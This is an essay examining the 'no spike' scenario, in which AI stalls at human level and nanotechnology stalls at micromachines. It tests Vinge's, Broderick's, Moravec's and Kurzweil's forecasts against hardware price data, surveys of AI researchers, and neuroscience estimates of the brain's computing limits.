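# The "no spike" scenario: whether AI stalls at human level and nanotechnology stalls at micromachines

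## What the "no spike" scenario claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which something more intelligent than any present-day human appears, and technology then changes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge also quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who remembered John von Neumann talking earlier about an approaching "singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect essential. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), Vinge explained that the term marks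 a place where the rules change and the future becomes harder to know, and that nothing has to become infinite.

Vinge argued that once something smarter than people drives progress, progress will speed up, and that progress will include making even smarter things in even less time. The British statistician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so as of December 2026, four years of that window remain.

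One version of the "no spike" scenario holds that after somebody builds a machine that matches the human mind, nothing better will follow soon, and perhaps not for a very long time. Vinge thought that if people can build a machine equal to a person, a superior one will surely follow soon. He spent far less effort on this step than on whether a machine could equal a person at all, which was the subject of most of the controversy in 1993. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) recounts a 1995 lecture in which Vinge made the same point by asking what people would build five months after they built a machine that matched the human mind.

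Damien Broderick (1944–2025) was an Australian novelist and critic. His book *The Spike* came out in Australia in 1997 and in a revised American edition in 2001, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Broderick, Damien*. He preferred "Spike" to "Singularity" because he found the older word clunky, according to an interview, Locus' *Damien Broderick* (2005). "Spike" also suggests the shape of the curve, which stays nearly flat and then shoots upward. His paper "Tearing Toward the Spike", presented in 2000, sorts possible futures into those that contain a Spike and those that do not. Broderick expected the Spike, but he included the other futures because an honest survey of the possibilities required them.

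### Four futures without a Spike

Broderick labels the no-spike options A i to A iv. In A i, catastrophe gets there first: a nuclear war, say, or an asteroid.

Option A ii is "steady as she goes". Civilisation survives, and things change slowly or not much at all, which Broderick suspects is what most people assume from day to day. He gives several reasons this might happen. AI may prove far harder than its enthusiasts think. Molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of molecule-sized machines to build products with atomic precision, may never get beyond much cruder devices. Or the machines may work, but governments suppress them and punish their inventors.

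In option A iii, growing computer power produces human-level AI, and then AI stalls. Option A iv is decline without a single great disaster. Resources run short and pollution mounts as poorer countries catch up with the consumption of rich ones.

Catastrophe, decline and suppression are about what societies do or what happens to them. They could prevent a Spike even if superintelligence were easy to build, and they imply nothing about whether AI or nanotechnology has a limit of its own. Option A iii is entirely technical, and A ii is partly technical. Only the technical claims can be tested against anatomy, physics, computer science and the record of machines that have been built.

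### The technical arguments

Broderick's most modest argument is that AI may be much harder to achieve than Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil claim. Moravec, a roboticist, and Kurzweil, an inventor, both predicted human-level machines in the first half of the twenty-first century. The argument is difficult to assess because "harder" could mean a delay of ten years or a delay without end. If the predicted dates passed without such machines, that would support the claim of a short delay but would be little evidence of a permanent one.

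His argument from evolution is more specific. Natural selection has produced no superintelligent variety of human in the last 100,000 years, so there may be a structural reason why brains cannot get much beyond the level of the greatest known minds. This inference requires that greater intelligence would have given our ancestors a net reproductive advantage, and that selection had enough time and suitable variation to produce it. Otherwise, the absence of superhumans could be explained without a structural limit. Even a ceiling on brains would limit AI only if its cause also applied to computers, which a limit set by the width of the birth canal, for instance, would not.

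The argument from search doesn't depend on biology. Research may make the easy gains up to human equivalence and then, even with machines helping, fail to find a path to a higher kind of mind through what Broderick calls a "murky search space". (A search space is the set of all candidate designs.) Better minds may well exist in that space, so more computing power or a cleverer search method would help at least somewhat, which would not be true of a structural ceiling.

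It is an awkward coincidence in this argument that the easy gains run out at the human level, rather than well below or well above it. The best explanation is probably that researchers can study brains and copy what people do up to that level, but have no working example beyond it.

The last argument is that nanotechnology may stop at microelectromechanical systems (MEMS), devices with micrometre-sized moving parts, made using chip-manufacturing methods. They could be very useful but would fall far short of the assembler, a proposed general-purpose molecular machine that would build products atom by atom, including copies of itself.

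### Never, stalled or merely slow

People who doubt the singularity often switch between three claims about AI. These claims conflict more than they first seem to, and different evidence counts against each.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI never reaches human level | A system that matches skilled people across most intellectual work |
| AI reaches human level and stalls there | AI that keeps improving past that point until it beats the best people across most of the same work |
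| AI passes human level, but more slowly than expected | AI that passes human level on or before the forecast dates |

Every success of AI on a human task weakens the first claim but not the second. The stall in option A iii requires AI to succeed first, so a critic who has argued for decades that machines cannot think would not be proved right if machines reached the human level and stalled there.

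Convincing evidence of a stall would be a long period without progress while the field kept receiving plenty of money, chips and researchers. A year or two would not be enough. If those inputs also fell sharply, the lack of progress might be due to a recession or a change in the law.

Whether AI has stalled at human level also depends a lot on where one sets that level. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than matching skilled people. Their "ASI", or artificial superintelligence, has to outperform large groups of experts on virtually everything. They suggest imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. AI could stall anywhere in the very large gap between these two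 bars, and observers would then disagree about whether it had stopped at human level or left people well behind.

AI also improves unevenly across tasks. Genewein and colleagues point out that the first system to qualify as AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are. They do not count AlphaGo and AlphaFold as superintelligence, although these systems are superhuman at Go and at predicting protein structures. Option A iii therefore has to be a claim about performance across many tasks, so neither superhuman play at one game nor a persistent weakness at one task settles whether it is true.

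The word "stall" is also ambiguous. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that speed could replace quality, and asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Broderick's arguments from evolution and from search are both about quality. If they hold, they rule out strong superhumanity, but a very large number of very fast human-level minds might still be able to do a great deal.

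The third claim, slow passage, is barely a no-spike claim. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) contrasted a "hard takeoff", perhaps over in less than 100 hours, with a "soft takeoff" that lasts years and may have no agreed beginning or end. He counted both as the singularity. If an AI surpassed people in 2045 and kept improving, some forecasts would be wrong, but the Spike would still arrive.

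### Vinge's own future without a singularity

Vinge's version of the scenario differs from Broderick's. His 1993 paper described a workshop held the year before, where most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If that minority was right, Vinge wrote, we might never see a singularity. Hardware progress would level off early in the 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. The world would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought this period would probably look like a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

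By 2005 he had moved the trouble to software. He proposed, half in jest, that the best achievable effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware beneath it. It is worth working through what this would imply. Write $S$ for software effectiveness and $H$ for hardware power, so that $S = k \log H$. If hardware grows exponentially, $H = H_0 e^{gt}$, then

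$$S = k \log H_0 + kgt$$

Software improves by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth rate falls, but it never stops improving. A stall therefore requires something to stop hardware from improving.

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) explains how progress could stall. In its "Age of Failed Dreams" scenario, software projects that try to exploit new hardware fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop wanting faster chips because nobody can put them to good use. Manufacturers then ease off, and Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, fails with no physical barrier in sight. Materials research stagnates too. By 2040, the singularity has not happened, and elderly technology enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking why.

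He sketched three long-run outcomes: a return to nuclear confrontation, a peaceful golden age, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He thought the Wheel of Time the most likely of the three, according to *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary by the Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk. He also said he still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

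Vinge listed these symptoms so that people could watch for them, and so far the evidence is against them. Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, by Genewein and colleagues' estimate, while computing power per dollar has kept rising about 1.5-fold a year. Another symptom on Vinge's 2007 list was that creating software would remain a matter of software engineering. In 2026 AI moved Bun, a codebase of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The Age of Failed Dreams seems to describe the period since 2007 poorly. This does not count against option A iii, in which the software works and then reaches a limit, because the Age of Failed Dreams was a story in which AI never arrives.

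### Seven routes

Broderick gave the no-spike options a low probability, largely because he saw so many ways for a Spike to happen. His paper lists seven:

- AI reaches human level and then improves itself.
- Computers directly augment human intelligence.
- Neuroscience and computing together allow people to upload their minds.
- The internet amplifies the joint intelligence of groups.
- MEMS and carbon-based devices lead on to molecular assembly.
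- Genetics leads to enhanced humans.
- People set out deliberately to bring the singularity about.

Blocking one route leaves the others open. A permanent halt at MEMS would close the fifth route but not directly affect the sixth. Vinge reasoned the same way in 1993, when he named four routes and treated their number as another reason for confidence.

How much the number of routes lowers the chance that all of them fail depends on whether they can fail separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven has an 80% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all seven fail is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%, but if one common cause would make them all fail, it stays at 80%. The truth is somewhere in between, and probably some way from full independence. Three of Broderick's routes begin with increasing computer power, and Vinge conceded that three of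 his own four depended largely on better hardware. In the 2007 talk, Vinge also linked the two halves of the no-spike scenario by saying that general-purpose assemblers fail to appear because they would have needed something like AI to succeed.

The same reasoning applies within a single technology. In an online exchange in October 1997, a correspondent named Hal said that the singularity always seems to be 20 to 30 years away, and predicted that computing would level off within ten years, as growth on an S-shaped curve does. In *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, Broderick (1997) agreed that every curve saturates but thought it plausible that new curves would continue the growth. For AI today, Genewein and colleagues describe four paths beyond human level: scaling up existing methods, finding new ones, combining many AI systems into collectives, and having AI improve AI. AI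 stalls at human level only if all four fail to get past it. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems, but expect it to remain difficult to predict when and where progress will level off.

Broderick gave the no-spike options low odds, but he had doubts about the trend toward a singularity. In the 2001 edition of his book, he rated ideas for "bogosity" from 0 (quantum theory) to 10 (the flat Earth). He gave both the supposed climb toward the singularity and near-term nanotechnology a provisional 5.

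## Moravec's and Kurzweil's projections checked against the record

Broderick's most modest argument was that AI may be harder to achieve than Moravec and Kurzweil claimed. Both men estimated how many calculations per second a computer would need to match a brain, then projected the fall in computing prices to predict when an ordinary machine could do that many. The hardware half of their forecasts is unusually easy to check because anyone can look up what a computer costs.

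### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina reports edges and movement at about a million points of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program of the 1990s needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes

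$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Moravec therefore multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The result depends heavily on that last multiplication. By Moravec's figures, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume would give only 10¹². He did scale by neuron count in the 1980s, with somewhat different inputs, and got 10¹³. Moravec (2004) explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. That is reasonable, but it isn't obvious that a neuron computes in proportion to its size. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called the step a "risky extrapolation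 that must serve until something better emerges".

Moravec also checked his brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the two figures agree. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that efficiency, and if the brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

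Kurzweil counted parts. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second in each connection:

$$10^{11} \times 10^3 \times 200 = 2 \times 10^{16}$$

The two estimates differ by a factor of 200. Both men put the number of connections at about 10¹⁴, so Moravec's total comes to one instruction per connection per second, and Kurzweil's to 200. Moravec assumed very efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of each group of about a thousand neurons, and he conceded that his allowance was probably too small to simulate a real neuron. Kurzweil later made a similar distinction. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, allows about 10¹⁶ calculations a second to reproduce what each brain region does, and about 10¹⁹ to simulate the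 important details of every neuron and connection.

Both headline figures leave out most of what happens inside a cell. Dettmers (2015) pointed out that proteins and local voltages process information even in neurons that are not firing, and that neurons adjust which proteins they make to suit the task. He thought simple counts could be too low by orders of magnitude. Kurzweil thought most of a neuron's complexity serves to keep it alive. Nobody has settled how much of the biological detail affects what a brain can do.

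*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is a later and much more careful attempt. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He measured computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers with decimal points. He found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second is enough to match the brain, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures both fall inside the plausible range, though Carlsmith gave less weight to arguments from the retina, partly because it differs from the rest of the brain.

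These are estimates of how much computing would be enough with the right software, and the true minimum could be lower. The range also leaves the date very uncertain. If computing per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, going from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ at the same price takes about 23 years.

### The dates

Moravec's dates moved later as his estimate of the computing power needed grew, though they hardly changed after the mid-1980s. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach his first target, 10¹² operations a second, in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the mid-1980s he expected 10¹³ in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he predicted 10¹⁴ in home computers before 2030. It isn't quite fair to call this a receding forecast, because the budget he assumed also fell from billions of dollars to about $1,000.

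Moravec expected the robots to come later than the hardware. He hoped for the first "universal robots", able to do almost any simple chore with the brainpower of a lizard, perhaps by 2010. Humanlike robots run by cheap computers would follow around 2039. In his *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots*, he was a little more cautious and projected that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

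Kurzweil's best-known dates are 2019, 2029 and 2045. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he said that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's computing power by 2019, and that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. The formula in his 2001 essay gives about 2023 for the $1,000 computer. In his 2005 book he predicted the singularity for 2045, by which time he expected machine intelligence to vastly exceed human intelligence. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both 2029 and 2045.

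### What $1,000 buys

Broderick assumed that computing power would double every year. In 2000 this was a fair reading of recent history. Moravec had found that capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s.

Kurzweil made the shortening into a law. In his model, computing power per dollar, *V*, is proportional to *W*, the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. That knowledge grows with *V* and with *N*, the amount of money people spend on computing, which itself grows exponentially:

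$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V, \qquad N = c_3 e^{c_4 t}$$

The percentage growth rate of *W* is then proportional to *N*, so it also rises exponentially. Under this model, computers should improve by a larger percentage every year.

They haven't. The gain of about 1.5 times a year that Genewein and colleagues report has held for six decades. From 2000 to 2026, that rate and yearly doubling give

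$$1.5^{26} \approx 38{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{26} \approx 67{,}000{,}000$$

Broderick's assumption overestimates the improvement by 2026 by a factor of nearly 1,800. At the slower rate, the improvement he would have expected by 2026 arrives around 2044. Even growth of 1.5 times a year may be too high an estimate for some kinds of chip. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, which would give a factor of only about 1,350 over the same period. The strongest evidence against Kurzweil's model is that a decade of rapidly rising spending on AI hardware has not made price-performance accelerate as his equations require.

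The research group Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar of specialised AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. The gains come in bursts, and an observer in early 2024 could easily have thought progress had stalled. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over.

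A graphics card is the obvious thing for an ordinary buyer to price. StorageReview lists Nvidia's RTX 5080 at a launch price of $999, but *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026) reported that it cost about twice as much by late October 2026. The card's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number, and AI programs can often use short, imprecise numbers. The table divides the speeds in HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Full Specs* by the two prices, leaving out the cost of the rest of the computer.

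| Type of number | Operations a second per $1,000, launch price | Operations a second per $1,000, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 2.8 × 10¹³ |
| 16-bit | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 5.6 × 10¹³ |
| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4-bit | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |

All of these are peak rates, which real programs seldom reach. The last row corresponds to the 1,801 trillion operations a second listed on NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5080* page, which is the most favorable measure of the card's speed.

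Moravec's projection has held up rather well. He projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ operations a second, and with three years left before his deadline it buys between about half and twice that in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Data-centre chips are similar. Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 works out at about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations a second for $1,000, although this is a pro rata figure, since each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

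His forecast for memory was less accurate. He thought a brain-equivalent machine would need 100 million megabytes, about one byte for each connection. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about one six-thousandth of that. Carlsmith warned that a computer that can do enough arithmetic can still lack the memory, or the speed of access to it, that the job requires.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast failed. He predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2023. In October 2026, it bought about 1/22 of that by the measure most favorable to his forecast, and about 1/700 in 32-bit arithmetic. If price-performance improves by 49% a year from here, $1,000 will buy the predicted amount around 2034 by the first measure and around 2043 by the second. His formula also predicts that $1,000 will buy the computing power of all human brains combined, 10²⁶ calculations a second, in about 2049.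 At 49% annual improvement, that would happen in the 2090s. Kurzweil said that errors of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would shift his dates by relatively few years, but this is true only if growth is as fast as he expected.

A crude comparison with a computer from Moravec's own time also supports the slower trend. His *Scientific American* article mentions a new Apple laptop that cost $1,600 and ran at more than 500 MIPS, or a little over 300 MIPS per $1,000. Measured by its 32-bit arithmetic, the 2026 graphics card provides about 90,000 times as much computing per dollar. The two machines are very different, but an increase of that size over some 27 years means growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

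Some of the recent progress depends on using less precise arithmetic. In Ponce's chart of Epoch AI's data, the best graphics card of 2022 gives over 50 billion FLOP per second per dollar. In 32-bit arithmetic, the RTX 5080 gave about 56 billion at its launch price and gives about 28 billion at its October 2026 price. Prices were still climbing that autumn, and graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which compares the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil expected years in which computing became more expensive.

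### How good were the forecasts of AI?

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil scored 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, or 86% in total. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had nine volunteers judge predictions from the same book to get a score from people other than Kurzweil. *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013) reports 531 judgements, of which about 43% were "true" or "weakly true" and about as many were "false" or "weakly false". Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions for 2019, and volunteers rated more than half of them plainly false.

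The gap between 86% and 43% probably comes largely from vague wording. If Kurzweil wrote that people would commonly use some device, he could point to a product on sale, while a volunteer might ask whether anyone they knew owned one. Nine volunteers are also a small panel. I still expect the independent scores to be closer to the truth, and they were lower for forecasts that reached further ahead.

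These scores cover many gadgets and are weak evidence about human-level AI. At least one prediction on that subject in the 2001 essay has come due. Kurzweil expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the century. In 2019 a leading language model, GPT-2, reportedly could not count reliably to ten. Our World in Data puts the training text of GPT-4, released in 2023, at roughly 2,000 times the length of the English Wikipedia. Kurzweil's date seems to have been a few years too early, which is fairly accurate for a forecast made two decades ahead.

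Moravec did worse with robots. No universal robot existed in 2010. He also expected machines to follow the path of animal evolution, from lizard to mouse to monkey to human, with abstract reasoning arriving in the last generation. Instead, AI systems proved long-open conjectures in mathematics before there was a robot that could do almost any simple chore. Another passage of Moravec's 1998 paper does have the order right. It compares computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

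The main dates, 2029, 2039 and 2045, are still in the future. But the version of Broderick's argument in which AI takes many decades longer than enthusiasts expected looks much weaker in December 2026 than it did in 2000. The hardware Kurzweil predicted is at least ten years late by his own measure, but AI is nowhere near that late.

### Cheap chips or large budgets?

This mismatch suggests that AI arrived for reasons other than those the two men gave. If human-level AI had to wait until $1,000 bought a brain's worth of computing, it would still be years away on Kurzweil's estimate.

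Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of AI's effective computing power by multiplying the yearly gains from cheaper hardware, higher spending, and better algorithms, which cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year.

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 \approx 11$$

Because the factors multiply, the fairest way to compare their contributions is by logarithm. Measured this way, cheaper hardware accounts for about 17% of the growth, spending for 38% and algorithms for 45%. The algorithmic figure is the least certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, ranging from just under threefold to about fourfold a year, and Genewein and colleagues also cite a sixfold estimate.

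The record of the largest training runs is similar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. Most of the increase came from companies buying more chips and running them longer. Algorithms and software also matter after training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

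Moravec had ruled out large budgets for AI. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade, but he thought nobody would use them for AI. He asked why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human" when people are cheap. But a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as it has chips for. Moravec left this out of his argument about cost, although the same paper describes factories that would train robot minds on computers perhaps 1,000 times more powerful than the robots' own and then copy the results into every robot.

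The brain estimates also leave out training, since they cover only the computation needed to run a mind that already exists. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. With a ratio anything like that, human-level AI was never going to appear first on a $1,000 computer.

Supercomputers also test the idea that hardware is enough. Japan's Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second in 2020, twenty times Kurzweil's figure for a brain, but human-level AI was not available that year. This fits Kurzweil's view that hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain's design, using scans made by microscopic robots by about 2030. Instead it came from training large networks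 on huge amounts of text and other data.

Moravec and Kurzweil do seem to have been right that computing power sets the pace of AI. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec replied that AI had made little progress between 1960 and 1990 because its programs had been stuck at about 1 MIPS. Computers had become far cheaper, but research groups used the savings to buy more machines and reduce their spending. When the power available to each program began to rise, long-stalled work on vision and speech started to succeed. Similarly, Our World in Data reports that building larger systems has contributed more to progress since 2010 than scientific breakthroughs have. In both periods, progress seems to have depended on how much computing power people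 applied to a single system, and price was only one influence on that amount.

This matters for the no-spike scenario because budgets can't grow 2.5-fold a year for very long. If spending stopped growing and the other two factors kept growing at their current rates, effective computing power would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of elevenfold, which is markedly slower but far from a stall. Flat spending could also slow the other two factors, since chip designers and AI researchers depend on the same money.

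Existing AI abilities would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, even without rising investment, the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. Even if AI stopped improving, the world could therefore still change a great deal as every household gained access to what only the largest companies can afford now.

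### What researchers expect after human level

None of this directly shows whether AI would stop at human level once it got there. Kurzweil wrote that once a computer achieves human intelligence, "it will necessarily soar past it", because computers are faster than neurons, remember perfectly and can pass a skill to one another in seconds. These advantages are real, but they don't guarantee that outcome. A million machines that share everything they know would be far more productive than a million people, but they might still fail to find a better kind of mind in Broderick's murky search space.

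Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about this step. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the first survey, sent in 2016 to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About one in five replied, 352 in all. Grace and her colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to assume this happens and estimate the chance that machines become "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point, and within thirty.

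The median answers were 10% for two years and 50% for thirty. In the 2022 survey of 738 respondents, they were 10% and 60%. The typical researcher therefore thought a rapid jump to superintelligence was unlikely, and gave roughly even odds to a gap of more than thirty years. This view is far more favourable to the no-spike scenario than Broderick's.

These numbers are weak evidence about Broderick's stall. In the question, "vastly better" meant vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper. A machine that stalled at human quality but cost almost nothing to run would count, so even a confident yes is compatible with his scenario. The question also starts from a higher level than Broderick does, since a machine that beats human workers at every task has already passed a skilled person in most of them.

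Answers of this kind also depend on phrasing. Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and the combined forecast was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. For the question of when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. The two descriptions are so similar that the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording. The date for high-level machine intelligence had been 2060 only a year earlier. Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences know the technology well, but that doesn't make them good at forecasting it. All three surveys came before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

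## Brain anatomy: is human intelligence near a biological ceiling?

Broderick inferred that brains have a structural limit because no superintelligent people have appeared in the last 100,000 years. Brains could have such a limit even if this argument for it is bad, so it makes sense to check the anatomy and the history separately. Any limits that come from neurons may or may not apply to machines.

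### Why larger brains are slower

A neuron sends signals along its axon, a thin fibre that branches and ends in synapses, the junctions with other neurons. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they take up more room, which pushes neurons further apart and makes signals travel further. *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) reports that axons and other fibres fill about 60% of the brain's grey matter, the tissue containing neurons' cell bodies and synapses. One analysis it cites suggests that this share keeps local delays as short as possible.

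Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick (1995), in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, worked out how little a brain gains from thicker axons. By their figures, an axon with a sheath of myelin, a fatty insulator, carries signals twice as fast if its volume quadruples. If every axon in the brain grew like this, the brain would have about four times its present volume and 1.59 times its present width. A signal would then cross it faster by a factor of

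$$\frac{2}{4^{1/3}} \approx 1.26$$

So a brain four times as large is only about 25% quicker, and the extra blood vessels it needs cut the gain to about 15%. In axons without myelin, speed rises only with the square root of width, so the same calculation gives 1.41/1.59, or about 0.89, and the larger brain is slower than the original. Doubling an axon's width also doubles its energy use for only about 40% more speed, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (Fox, 2011).

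Making neurons smaller would shorten the paths, but noise limits how small they can get. Axons carry current through ion channels, molecular pores that sometimes open at random because of heat. A very thin axon has so few of them that a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. Scientific American reports that the brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

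Long-distance wiring also grows faster than the tissue it connects. White matter consists of the long axons that run between distant parts of the brain. Laughlin and Sejnowski explain its growth with a simple argument. The number of long axons is proportional to the volume of grey matter, *G*, and their average length is proportional to the cube root of that volume, so the volume of white matter, *W*, should follow

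$$W \propto G \times G^{1/3} = G^{4/3}$$

Across 59 mammal species, white matter volume scales as grey matter volume to the power of about 1.23, so doubling the grey matter requires about 2.3 times as much white matter. White matter would have to grow much faster if every neuron connected to every other, but neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. Two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, have roughly a one in a hundred chance of a direct connection, compared with about one in a million for distant neurons.

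### Three brains compared

Having fewer connections saves space, but a signal then has to pass through more synapses on its way. If each unit connects to *I* others, a signal can reach *I* units in one step, *I*² in two steps and *Iᴾ* in *P* steps. To be able to reach all *M* synapses, which Cochrane and colleagues treat as the brain's memory elements, it needs

$$P = \frac{\log M}{\log I}$$

steps. They compared three brains with 10¹⁵ synapses each, assuming that a synapse takes 2 milliseconds to pass on a signal and that signals travel at 10 metres a second.

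| Connections per unit | Steps | Diameter | Time at synapses | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 (human) | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| 10¹⁵ (fully connected) | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

The sparsely connected brain would fit inside a walnut, but it takes five times as long as the human one because synapses delay its signals so much. The fully connected brain needs only one step, but it is as wide as a football pitch is long, and a signal takes ten seconds to cross it. These diameters don't quite follow from the paper's rule that a brain's volume is proportional to *I*, which gives about 0.6 cm and 460 m. With the corrected sizes, the human brain is still much faster than either.

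These three cases are too far apart to show much about how close the human brain is to the best design. For cases in between, the same formula gives total delays of about 17 milliseconds for 100 connections per unit, 15 for 1,000, 18 for 10,000 and 28 for 100,000. So human connectivity is in roughly the right region, but delay changes very little near the optimum, and on delay alone a smaller brain with fewer connections would do slightly better.

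Cochrane and colleagues also found a broad plateau when they varied axon speed as well as the number of connections. The best brain on that plateau has about twice the present human volume, and the human brain is 20–30% below it in processing ability. In their conclusion, they report 10–20% instead, without explaining the change. Together, the two ranges imply that the best possible brain of this type would process about 11–43% more than ours.

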